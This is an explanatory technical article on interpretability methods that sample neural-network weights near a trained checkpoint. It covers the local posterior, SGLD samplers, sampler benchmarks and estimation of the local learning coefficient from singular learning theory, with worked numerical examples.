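# Observing the Inside of a Neural Network by Sampling the Weights Around It

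## Weights, loss and the posterior around a trained network

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the network's error on example data. The result is a single list of numbers, or one point in a space with one dimension per weight. Since about 2023, a group of researchers has studied trained networks by drawing samples from a probability distribution over the weights near that point and recording how the network's behaviour varies from sample to sample. Two behaviours that rise and fall together across the samples probably depend on some of the same internal mechanisms.

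The methods belong to interpretability, the study of what networks have learned and how they compute their outputs. Their theoretical basis is singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators over some twenty years, as the mathematician Daniel Murfet told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Murfet and the research group Timaeus then used the theory to make measurements on real networks. In 2026, researchers from Timaeus and from the Alignment Team of the UK AI Security Institute founded a larger nonprofit for alignment research. Clark (2026) reported on it in *Import AI 461* under its first name, Sequent. Two weeks after the launch, the founders renamed it Resolution because a formal verification startup already had the name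 (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Resolution lists Murfet and three others from Timaeus on its founding team. Timaeus researchers wrote or co-wrote much of the literature on these methods, which matters when weighing it.

### Weights, activations and loss

When a network receives an input, each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same for all inputs. For a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each possible next token.

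A training example z is a context x together with the token y that in fact followed it. The per-example loss is

ℓ_z(w) = −log p(y | x, w),

where p(y | x, w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The average loss L_n(w) is the mean of the per-example losses over a dataset of n examples. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, separate this quantity from the population loss, the average over the entire distribution from which the data come. The theorems concern the population loss. Nobody can compute it, so experiments use L_n.

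Because L_n is an average, a small change in the weights can raise the loss on some tokens and lower it on others while leaving L_n almost unchanged. Most of the measurements built on weight sampling use these per-token changes around a checkpoint w*, the weights of a network at one saved moment of training.

### A transformer and the induction mechanism

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture as a set of components that add to one running total, the residual stream. The stream holds one vector of activations for each token position. Each layer adds the output of its attention heads to the stream, and then the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP). After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

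An attention head moves information between positions using four weight matrices. The first two produce a "query" and a "key" at each position, and how well a query matches a key determines how much one position attends to another. The third matrix produces the content to move, and the fourth writes the result back into the residual stream. An MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Broadly, according to Barez and colleagues, heads route and combine information across the text, while MLPs transform it and often supply stored facts. A component is a chosen subset of the weights, typically one head or one MLP layer.

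Induction is the best understood mechanism inside transformers, and a convenient running example. Given the sequence A B C A B, a network with this mechanism predicts C, because C followed B the last time. In a small two-layer transformer the work takes two heads:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of C now also carries a trace of the B before it.
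2. An induction head in the second layer, working at the second B, finds the position with a trace of B, attends to it, and raises the probability of the token there, which is C.

Without the first step, the position of C and the second B would have no information in common to match on. This is why the mechanism needs two attention layers, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes. A circuit is a set of components, such as these two heads, that together carry out an identified computation.

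Ablation, the removal of a component's output, provides evidence that the heads do this. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of setting the output of every induction head to zero in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On synthetic token sequences, the two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest lost most of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

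*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines induction in a way that a program can detect in ordinary text. A token v completes an induction pattern when the pair u v occurred earlier in the context, u has just occurred again, and v follows at most 5 percent of the occurrences of u in the data as a whole. The last condition excludes common pairs, which a network could complete without using the earlier occurrence.

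### Reading activations and moving weights

Most interpretability work starts from activations: a researcher runs the network on an input and tries to decode the information they hold. The "logit lens", for instance, applies the network's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the computation ended there. On A B C A B, one might see C enter the top twenty candidates halfway through the network and reach first place at the end. The method shows one computation on one input. Its weakness, which Barez and colleagues stress, is that the network may not use the information a researcher can decode. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, such as ablation.

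Weight sampling studies a network by changing its weights and measuring how its losses respond. Suppose a researcher slightly changes the weights of an induction head and runs the altered network on thousands of passages. Predictions that depend on the head get better or worse, while others hardly change. Across many different changes of this kind, the losses on repeated phrases in a legal contract, a program and a novel should rise and fall together, even though the texts share no words. The researcher does not have to guess beforehand what the activations encode. However, the result describes a whole collection of texts and does not directly show what the network represented while processing any one of them. The shared pattern of losses is also not enough, alone, to identify the circuit that produces it.

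A trained network tolerates large weight changes in some directions and breaks after tiny ones in others. Random noise of equal size in every direction is therefore a poor choice, because noise small enough for the sensitive directions would explore almost nothing in the tolerant ones. The loss should determine the distribution of changes, with larger changes in directions where the loss rises slowly.

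### The local posterior

The distribution in use is the local posterior,

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² ).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": a constant, which sampling does not require, makes the total probability one.

The first term comes from Bayesian statistics. With β = 1, the factor exp(−n L_n(w)) is the likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities that the network gives to the n correct answers. This is because the loss on each example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to its correct answer. Multiplying the likelihood by a prior, which is how plausible each setting of the weights was before the data, yields the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Other values of β raise the likelihood to a power, so the data count for more or less.

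Because n and β appear only as a product, nβ controls how strongly the distribution favours low loss. This product is called the inverse temperature, a term from physics, where a system at low temperature settles into its states of lowest energy. Some authors use the term for β alone. If nβ = 30 and we ignore the second term, weights whose average loss is 0.01 higher than the checkpoint's have about 74 percent of the checkpoint's density, and weights whose average loss is 0.1 higher have about 5 percent.

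The second term penalises the squared distance from w*, summed over all the weights, with a coefficient γ called the localization strength. In directions where the loss is flat, only this penalty limits how far a weight moves from w*, and the typical distance is about 1/√γ, or 0.1 for γ = 100. Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced the term in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) as a substitute for a hard boundary. The theory calls for averages over a small ball around w*, but keeping a sampler inside a ball is awkward, and a smooth Gaussian penalty has much the same effect.

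Baker and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this local distribution to the global posterior over all possible weights. First, researchers want to know about the network that training produced, whereas the global posterior covers every network that fits the data, including networks that solve the task in other ways. Second, sampling from the global posterior is computationally infeasible, but researchers can draw approximate samples near a checkpoint with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient steps.

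Localization centers the prior on the trained weights, so the prior can hardly express a belief held before seeing the data. The distribution is better understood as a measuring instrument with two settings, nβ and γ. The theory also assumes that w* is a local minimum of the population loss. Elliott and Murfet acknowledge that training in practice stops at a point that is only approximately a local minimum. Samples may then drift to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's.

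A larger gap separates Bayesian learning from training by gradient steps. Murfet told Filan that applying predictions about Bayesian learning to gradient training is not yet rigorously justified. That justification is needed to explain why training arrived at a checkpoint, but not to measure the checkpoint itself.

### Degeneracy

Degeneracy is the presence of directions in which the weights can change with little or no change in the loss. The simplest example has two weights, u and v, and the loss

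L(u, v) = (u + v)².

Raising u by some amount and lowering v by the same amount does not change the loss. The best weights therefore form the line v = −u rather than a single point.

With nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the local posterior around the checkpoint u = v = 0 is a Gaussian with exponent −30(u + v)² − ½(u² + v²). The sum u + v, which the loss restrains, has a standard deviation of about 0.13. The difference u − v, which only the localization term restrains, has a standard deviation of about 1.41, eleven times as large. Each weight on its own has a standard deviation of about 0.71, but the correlation between them is −60/61, or about −0.98, so samples with a high u have a low v. The samples thus show that the loss depends on the two weights through their sum, which their separate values at the checkpoint could not show. Without the localization term, the density would be constant along an infinite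 line and would not define a probability distribution.

Real networks have many kinds of degeneracy, some of which come from the architecture. In a network with the common ReLU activation function, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the output. Murfet, in the interview with Filan, called such symmetries boring, since one can find them without knowing what the network has learned. The interesting degeneracies differ from one solution to another. At some points, a network can also change in either of two ways without raising the loss, but not in both at once. For example, if the loss is u²v², one can move either u or v freely from the origin, but moving both raises the loss.

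Standard statistical theory excludes all this by assumption. It requires that different parameters give different predictions and that the Fisher information, the matrix that measures how steeply predictions change as the weights move in each direction, be positive in every direction. Lau and colleagues call models that meet both conditions regular and all others singular. As data accumulate, the posterior of a regular model approaches an ever narrower Gaussian around one best setting of the weights. Many familiar formulas for regular models require inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For (u + v)², every entry of that matrix is 2, so its determinant is zero and it has no inverse. Elliott and Murfet rebuild the older formulas on posterior averages and covariances because these require no inversion. Watanabe's theory describes how such averages behave when the loss is degenerate,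 and it provides a measure of the degeneracy around a checkpoint, the local learning coefficient (LLC).

### Observables

An observable is any function of the weights whose average or covariance researchers measure under the local posterior. This term also comes from physics. Physicists can't follow the individual atoms of a magnet, but they can measure its total magnetisation, a single number with a stable average, and use its response to an outside field to infer how the atoms are coupled. For a network, the loss on a single token and the average loss over a dataset are both observables. To study one component, Baker and colleagues use the rise in average loss when only that component's weights vary and the rest stay at their trained values. An observable's susceptibility is how its average responds to a slight shift in the data.

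An observable that stays constant near the checkpoint is uninformative, because it has no variance and no covariance with anything. In the two-weight example, u + v barely changes, so a researcher who recorded only that would miss the flat line, but could find it immediately by recording u − v. For losses without degeneracy, Elliott and Murfet derive the general rule that, to leading order, each direction contributes to a covariance in inverse proportion to the curvature of the loss along it. Flat directions therefore dominate, provided that both observables vary along them.

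The choice of component matters just as much. If v alone is the component and u is held at zero, the loss becomes v², the standard deviation of v drops from 0.71 to 0.13, and the flat direction disappears. The weights and the loss function are the same as before, but v now looks tightly constrained because u can no longer change to compensate. In a transformer, a head whose errors another head could offset will likewise look more constrained when sampled alone than when the two vary together.

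How much a change in the weights raises the loss depends on the dataset. If the texts contain many repeated names and phrases, the loss is sensitive to the weights that an induction head uses to match earlier tokens. On short texts without repetition, those weights could change with almost no effect on the loss. The head would then appear to do nothing, even though the trained network is the same in both cases.

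## How weight samples are drawn near a trained network

Nobody can draw weights directly from the local posterior of a large network, so researchers need an approximation. The classical choice in Bayesian statistics is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian. It treats the loss near the checkpoint as a quadratic function. At a minimum the first derivatives are zero, which leaves

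L_n(w) ≈ L_n(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at w*. Inserting this expression into exp(−nβ L_n(w)) gives a Gaussian centered on w* with covariance (nβH)⁻¹. Along a direction where the loss has curvature μ, the variance is 1/(nβμ).

A flat direction has μ = 0, so its variance would be infinite and the Gaussian does not exist. The classical volume formula fails for the same reason. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) recall in *From Global to Local* that, around an ordinary minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within δ of the lowest value is roughly proportional to det(H)^(−1/2) δ^(d/2), where d is the number of weights. A single flat direction makes det(H) zero, so the formula gives an infinite volume.

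The localization term removes the division by zero. It changes the covariance to (nβH + γI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, so a flat direction gets the finite variance 1/γ. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) use a Gaussian of this form in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. The Gaussian approximation is exact for the loss (u + v)², which is quadratic, but badly wrong for u²v². Every second derivative of u²v² is zero at the origin, so with γ = 1 the approximation treats u and v as independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an average loss of 1. Under the actual local posterior with nβ = 30, most samples lie near one of the two axes, and the average loss is about 0.011.

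Sampling one component alone can create this problem even when the full network does not have it. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the loss (y + x²)² has positive curvature in the y direction at the origin. Freezing y at zero turns the loss into x⁴, whose second derivative there is zero. Second derivatives at the checkpoint are therefore not enough, so a sampler has to respond to the loss at many points.

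### One step of SGLD

SGLD builds a chain of weight settings, each a small random modification of the one before. The update is

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2) [ nβ ∇L_m(w_t) + γ (w_t − w*) ] + √ε η_t.

Here ε is the step size, ∇L_m is the gradient of the average loss on a batch of m examples, and η_t is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise for every weight. Each step combines three movements:

1. The loss gradient moves the weights downhill, as in ordinary training.
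2. The localization term pulls them back toward the checkpoint, in proportion to their distance from it.
3. The noise pushes every weight in a random direction, which stops the chain from settling at the bottom.

The update scales the downhill movement by ε/2 and the noise by √ε so that, for very small steps, the chain visits each region in proportion to its probability under the local posterior. Giorgio Parisi proposed this sampling method in 1981, and Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced the version with batches in 2011. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the same update, in four chains, to a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with about 9 billion weights.

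*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used nβ = 30, γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.00005. With these settings, if a weight is 0.1 from its checkpoint value and the loss has slope 0.2 there, the gradient moves the weight by 0.00015 in one step. The localization term moves it by a negligible amount, and the noise typically moves it by 0.007, about 47 times as far as the gradient. Because the noise partly cancels itself, its total effect over t steps grows only in proportion to √t. A steady gradient's effect grows in proportion to t and equals the noise's after about 2,200 steps, which is why chains need thousands of steps.

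Chains may need far more steps in flat directions. With no loss gradient, the pull toward the checkpoint takes about 2/(εγ) steps to have its effect, which is four million at these settings, but the chains ran for only 4,000. In that time a weight in a flat direction moves about 0.45 from its starting value, whereas its standard deviation under the local posterior is 10. The length of the run, not γ, therefore determines how far such weights move. For a quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues derive how the average loss over a finite chain depends on the curvatures, the step size and the number of steps. A perfectly flat direction adds nothing to this average, so an estimate based on it can still be accurate when the chain is too short to explore that direction. Covariances are more vulnerable to short runs, because the loss on a single token may change along a direction in which the loss averaged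 over tokens does not.

### Batches, burn-in and several chains

Traditional samplers compute the gradient over the entire dataset at every step, which takes too much computation for modern networks. If the gradient is computed on a batch of examples instead, a sampling step takes about as much computation as a training step. Lau and colleagues also reuse the batch losses, which the sampler has already computed for its gradients, as estimates of the full loss. Using batches adds a second source of randomness, the choice of examples, which does not appear in the formula for the local posterior.

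The chain starts at the checkpoint, where the loss is lower than at almost any typical sample. The loss therefore rises at first and then levels off, and including the rise makes the average too low. Users discard this first stretch, called the burn-in. Lau and colleagues discarded 90 percent of each chain in their experiments on linear networks. The same pattern appears outside interpretability research. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), chains that started from trained sleep-scoring networks first moved away from the checkpoint and then drifted less, though occasional spikes remained. The study treats the samples as approximate.

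Running several independent chains shows how much an estimate varies by chance. Studies commonly run three to eight. But the chains all start at the same checkpoint, so they can agree because none has moved far from it yet.

### A separate step size for each weight

Plain SGLD uses one ε for all weights. The steepest direction limits it, and progress elsewhere is slow. RMSProp preconditioning, borrowed from an optimisation method of that name, gives every weight its own step size. For weight i with gradient g_i, the sampler keeps a running average of the squared gradient,

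v_i ← b v_i + (1 − b) g_i²,

and uses the step size ε_i = ε / (√v_i + a), where b is a number between 0 and 1 and a is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Weights with large gradients take small steps, and weights with small gradients take large ones. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a sampler of this kind on reinforcement learning agents.

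The correction sets each weight's step size separately, so it cannot adjust for a flat direction that combines several weights. For example, the loss (u + v)² is flat along the line v = −u, but its gradients with respect to u and v are always equal. Both weights therefore get the same step size, and steps along the line are scaled no differently from steps across it.

### Why the convergence theorems do not apply

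Under mild conditions, the Langevin process has the desired distribution as its equilibrium in the limit of infinitely small steps. Real chains take finite steps, and most theorems about them assume that the gradient of the log density is globally Lipschitz, meaning that the gradients at any two points differ by at most a fixed constant α times the distance between the points. Under this assumption, the gradient grows at most linearly.

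A quadratic loss meets this condition, and a small enough step size keeps the chain stable from any starting point. For the density exp(−w⁴), however, the update without noise is w − 2εw³. With ε = 0.01, a chain at w = 5 moves inward to 2.5, but one at w = 11 overshoots to −15.6, then to about 61, then to about −4,400. With a smaller ε, the chain still diverges beyond some point, only farther out, and the noise can in principle eventually carry it past that point. The localization term does not prevent this, because its inward pull makes an overshooting step slightly longer.

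Networks with several layers multiply weights together, which produces losses of this kind. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove this for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices W_1, …, W_N with no nonlinear function in between. On a regression task, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so with two layers the gradient is already cubic. Only the one-layer network, whose minimum is not degenerate, satisfies the assumptions. The assumptions fail because of degeneracy that arises when weights multiply one another, which is common in neural networks. Degeneracy alone does not violate them, since the loss (u + v)² is degenerate but has a linear gradient.

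A second gap is that Watanabe's theorem on estimating the LLC requires a bounded region of weights, but a Gaussian localization term has no boundary. Sampling may work in practice because a chain that starts at the bottom of a valley in the loss and runs for a limited time never comes near the points where it would diverge. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the explanation as an open problem, particularly what determines the region a chain effectively covers.

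*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives a partial result. It bounds how far apart two chains can drift if γ exceeds nβ times a constant from its assumptions and the step size is small enough. With nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, that constant would have to be below 0.0004. Other researchers modify the algorithm, for example with "tamed" Langevin methods, which limit the effect of very large gradients. *The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity* (2026) used one to train nanochat, a small language model. The results were good, but they are not evidence about sampling because the method was used only for training.

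### A benchmark with exact answers

Even without a theorem, researchers can test samplers on networks where the right answer is known. Hitchcock and Hoogland used deep linear networks. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix can, but its weights are highly degenerate because multiplying one layer by any invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. Mathematicians have derived exact LLCs for these networks. The LLC is the exponent that describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the loss tolerance shrinks. Samplers estimate it as nβ times the average rise in loss above the checkpoint.

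The main experiments covered networks in four size classes, with about 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights. The largest networks had up to 40 layers. To obtain optimal weights with a known LLC, the researchers began with simple matrices of zeros and ones and changed the basis of each layer at random, which leaves the LLC unchanged. All these optimal weights were of the most degenerate type. Each test used a single chain of 50,000 steps, with γ = 1 and batches of 500 examples. Only the last tenth of the steps counted.

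They compared five samplers:

- plain SGLD;
- SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning;
- an "Adam-like" SGLD, which also averages the gradient itself over recent steps;
- SGHMC, which gives the weights momentum and friction;
- SGNHT, which adjusts the friction as it runs.

The main measure was relative error, defined as the true LLC minus the estimate, all divided by the true LLC. Every sampler reached an average error of zero at some step size. But at the step sizes where plain SGLD had the best average error, a significant fraction of its runs broke down numerically. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million, and uncertain at 100,000.

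Many applications need only the order of LLCs, for example whether the LLC rises or falls during training, so the benchmark also counts how often two estimates are in the same order as the true values. On the larger networks, the RMSProp and Adam versions again did well over a wider range of step sizes. They began to order networks correctly at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values, so a sampler can rank networks well even when its estimates are inaccurate.

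The two adaptive samplers fail differently when the step size is too large. The RMSProp version returns values orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of d/2, and its loss shows large spikes. The Adam version deteriorates gradually, with no obvious sign. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider the abrupt failure an advantage because a real network offers no exact answer to compare against, so a gradual failure could go unnoticed.

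However, the results depend on the kind of point. In a separate test on networks of up to about 10,000 weights, the researchers included generic optimal points, which are less degenerate on average. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic points but underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. The RMSProp and Adam versions systematically overestimated the LLC at generic points, and the researchers could not explain why. The two samplers with momentum did best overall. Nobody knows whether this ranking would hold for larger networks, because computing exact LLCs at their generic points is infeasible. It is also unclear which kind of point a trained language model resembles, and deep linear networks do not contain every form of degeneracy.

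The final test used a four-layer transformer with attention heads and no MLPs, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the LLCs of individual heads through training at four step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.003. The RMSProp version gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, with fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version returned "not a number", while plain SGLD could instead return a plausible but inaccurate value with no warning. No exact LLC exists for this network, so the comparison measures only consistency, and a sampler with a constant bias would pass it. Plain SGLD's failure on this easier test is still a good reason to prefer the RMSProp version.

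### How the settings change an estimate

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) studies grokking, the sudden improvement of a network on new data long after it has fitted its training data. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues estimated the LLC of one trained network repeatedly, changing only the sampler's settings, and the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. At each of several step sizes, the relationship between the LLC estimate and γ was log-linear, meaning that equal steps in one correspond to equal ratios in the other.

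A perfect sampler would not remove the dependence on γ. For a quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues show that the exact value of the estimate is

½ Σ_i nβμ_i / (nβμ_i + γ),

with one term for each direction i of curvature μ_i. With nβ = 30 and μ = 1, a direction contributes 0.48 when γ = 1, 0.12 when γ = 100 and 0.015 when γ = 1,000. In the limit of large nβ, every curved direction counts for one half. At realistic settings, the estimate counts mainly the directions whose curvature is large compared with γ/nβ.

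Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials to data on short intervals and obtained LLCs below the theoretical value, probably because of weak curvature. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by one changes the output by less than one millionth, so that direction adds almost nothing to the estimate at γ = 1. The paper attributes the low values to different polynomials coinciding on a short interval, which is impossible because two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical.

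Published settings differ greatly:

| Study | nβ | Step size ε | γ | Steps discarded, then kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, linear networks of 100 million weights | about 72,000 | 0.00000002 | 1 | 45,000, then 5,000 |
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | 30 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 2,500, then 1,500 |
| Cullen and colleagues | 30 | 0.0001 | 5 | 100, then 600 |

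Even within one paper, Lakkapragada used step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 and values of γ from 1 to 5 across experiments. So an LLC of 40 in one paper and 80 in another is not evidence that the second network is more complex. Cullen and colleagues use the same settings in all their runs and interpret only trends and scaling. Trends do seem more reliable than values. For linear networks of width 100 and rank r, the theoretical LLC is 100r − 0.5r², and Lakkapragada's estimates followed a curve with the terms 87.3r − 0.43r². The curve has the right shape, but both coefficients are about 13 percent too small.

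Holding the settings fixed has a drawback, because different networks need different settings. Lau and colleagues had to reduce the step size by a factor of 25 between their smallest and largest linear networks. For image networks, they calibrated once and used the same settings for every checkpoint in a set of experiments. This makes the checkpoints comparable, but the settings may suit some of them better than others. The same settings can also affect equivalent networks differently, because rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights without changing the network's output still changes the distances that γ penalises.

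### Checking a chain

The step size comes first. Lau and colleagues borrow a test from an older method, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which accepts or rejects each step with a probability that corrects for numerical error. They compute this acceptance probability on perhaps one step in twenty, without rejecting anything, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower value calls for a smaller step size, and a higher one permits a larger step size to save time. (Their appendix prints the two directions the wrong way round.)

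The next check is a plot of the loss against the step number, which should be level after burn-in. Even a slow upward slope can mean that the LLC estimate is much too low. A level plot is necessary but not sufficient, since weights can keep drifting along flat directions without changing the loss. Successive samples also resemble one another, so Cullen and colleagues advise reporting the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would be equally informative.

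A sudden fall in the loss means the chain has found a different solution. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) shows a chain in a very small network dropping into another solution with lower loss because the step size was badly set. Smaller steps helped but required longer chains.

A negative LLC estimate is another warning, because the true LLC cannot be negative. It can occur even when the sampler works perfectly. Ji and colleagues analyse a quadratic loss whose minimum lies some distance from the checkpoint. With curvature 1, nβ = 30 and γ = 1, a distance of 0.18 is enough to make the estimate negative. Raising γ may remove the negative estimate without fixing its cause, and if γ is too large, the samples reflect little except the localization term. For problematic chains, Lau and colleagues recommend γ values between 1 and 10, with smaller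 steps and longer runs.

A careful user also repeats the measurement over a grid of settings and looks for a region where the result changes little. Finally, the user checks how far the chain has moved the weights, because Ji and colleagues found that chains run at standard settings on the language model Pythia-1B moved weights by several times their typical size. Comparing the network's predictions at the sampled weights with those at the checkpoint shows whether the samples still describe the same network.

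## The local learning coefficient, for a whole network and for one component

The exact definition of the LLC rests on a law about volumes of nearly optimal weights. Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss L, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in a small ball around w* whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. Watanabe proved the law for the whole space of weights, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single checkpoint. As ε approaches zero,

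V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant c depends on details such as the steepness of the valley, and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. When m = 1, the logarithmic factor disappears, and halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. Locating a point in the smaller volume takes λ more bits. If the LLC is 20, halving ε leaves about a millionth of the volume.

### Exponents for simple losses

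Suppose a network has one weight w and its loss is w². The condition w² < ε holds between −√ε and √ε, so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2) and the LLC is 1/2. For the loss w⁴, V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. If ε falls by a factor of 10,000, the first interval becomes 100 times shorter and the second only 10 times shorter. A weight the network does not use contributes 0 to the LLC, because its whole range stays within the tolerance however small ε is.

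Steepness does not affect the exponent. The loss 100w² gives an interval ten times narrower than w², but both intervals shrink at the same rate. For a similar reason, as Lau and colleagues prove, the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of the weights that preserves the loss. Measures based on second derivatives generally lack this invariance. In practical LLC estimates, the localization term weakens it.

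When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, the terms' exponents add. An ordinary minimum that curves upward in all d directions therefore has an LLC of d/2, half the number of weights. The loss (u + v)² has an LLC of only 1/2, since it rises in one direction and is flat in the other. So Cullen and colleagues interpret 2λ, twice the LLC, as an effective number of dimensions.

Exponents do not add when weights multiply one another. For u²v² on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the volume is

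V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

The LLC is 1/2, as for a single quadratic direction, but the multiplicity is 2. The logarithm arises because the low-loss region is a cross along the two axes.

A network with a low LLC can still compute something complex. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w, between 0 and 1, that outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ is correct, the best weight is w = 1 and the LLC is 1/2. If f₂ is correct, the best weight is w = 0, where the squared error grows only as w¹⁶, and the LLC is 1/16. The lookup table is more complex by any ordinary standard, but representing it in this model requires less precision in w. The example is contrived, and real networks may behave differently, but the LLC measures complexity relative to a particular architecture.

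Mathematicians know exact LLCs for only a few kinds of network. Cullen and colleagues add to these two-layer networks in which each hidden neuron squares its input. With d inputs, p outputs and K hidden neurons, each neuron has d + p weights, but rescaling its incoming and outgoing weights against each other can leave the output unchanged. This removes one direction per neuron from the count, so a generic solution has an LLC of K(d + p − 1)/2, up to a ceiling that wide networks reach. With 14 inputs, 7 outputs and 10 hidden neurons, the LLC is 100, slightly below the 105 it would be with no degeneracy. Solutions that use fewer distinct neurons have lower LLCs.

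*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound for a broader class of networks with one hidden layer, including ones with redundant hidden neurons. The bound matches known values for networks with a single input, but can exceed them for networks with more. No comparable formula exists for a transformer, so researchers have to estimate its LLC.

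### The estimator and its finite settings

The estimator is

λ̂ = nβ ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) ),

where E is the average under the local posterior. To see why this works, set the localization term aside and suppose that V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. The volume of weights whose rise in loss is close to ε is then proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the posterior multiplies it by exp(−nβε). The rise in loss therefore follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ.

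Lau and colleagues reach the same formula by a different method, which requires β = 1/log n. With a million examples, this gives their nβ of about 72,000. They conjecture, but have not proved, that replacing the ball with a localization term leaves the exponent unchanged under suitable conditions on γ.

The formula for a quadratic loss, ½ Σ nβμ/(nβμ + γ), follows from the variance of the local posterior. Along a direction with curvature μ, that variance is 1/(nβμ + γ), so the loss rises by ½μ/(nβμ + γ) on average. Multiplying this by nβ gives the direction's term in the sum.

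With nβ = 1,000, γ = 10 and three directions with curvatures 1, 0.01 and 0, the terms before halving are 0.990, 0.5 and 0, so the estimate is about 0.745. The theoretical LLC is 1, because two directions are curved. With nβ = 30 the same formula gives 0.39, and with nβ = 100,000 it gives 0.995.

If the flat direction were quartic, with loss w⁴, the quadratic formula would still put its contribution at zero, but under the actual posterior at nβ = 1,000 and γ = 10 it would contribute about 0.22, close to the theoretical 1/4. The estimate converges more slowly for losses with multiplicity above 1, because the correction from the logarithmic factor shrinks only as 1/log(nβ).

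Estimates can be negative when w* is not a minimum, because some nearby weights then have a lower loss. The theoretical law also no longer applies, because those weights remain within the tolerance even as ε goes to zero. With curvature 1, nβ = 30 and γ = 1, a direction whose minimum is 0.5 away from the checkpoint contributes about −3.3, enough to cancel the contributions of nearly seven directions of the same curvature that are at their minimum. A positive total therefore doesn't prove that the checkpoint is at a minimum, since some directions may have lowered the estimate without making it negative.

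### What the LLC of a whole network tracks

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on a standard set of small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each produced networks with lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images. The training loss reached zero in most of these runs, so it could not distinguish the networks. Because the comparison varied one setting at a time and repeated each run with five random seeds, it is good evidence that the estimate follows some real property of the solutions, though not that a low LLC causes the better accuracy.

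Bayesian theory gives one reason to expect the LLC to change abruptly during learning. The posterior probability of a region around w* depends on its free energy, which for large n is approximately

F ≈ n L_n(w*) + λ log n.

Regions with lower free energy have more probability. Suppose one solution has an LLC of 5, and another has an LLC of 10 but a loss lower by 0.01. With n examples, the second solution's lower loss reduces its free energy by 0.01n relative to the first, while its higher LLC adds 5 log n. The simpler solution is therefore favoured up to about 4,200 examples, and the one with lower loss is favoured beyond that.

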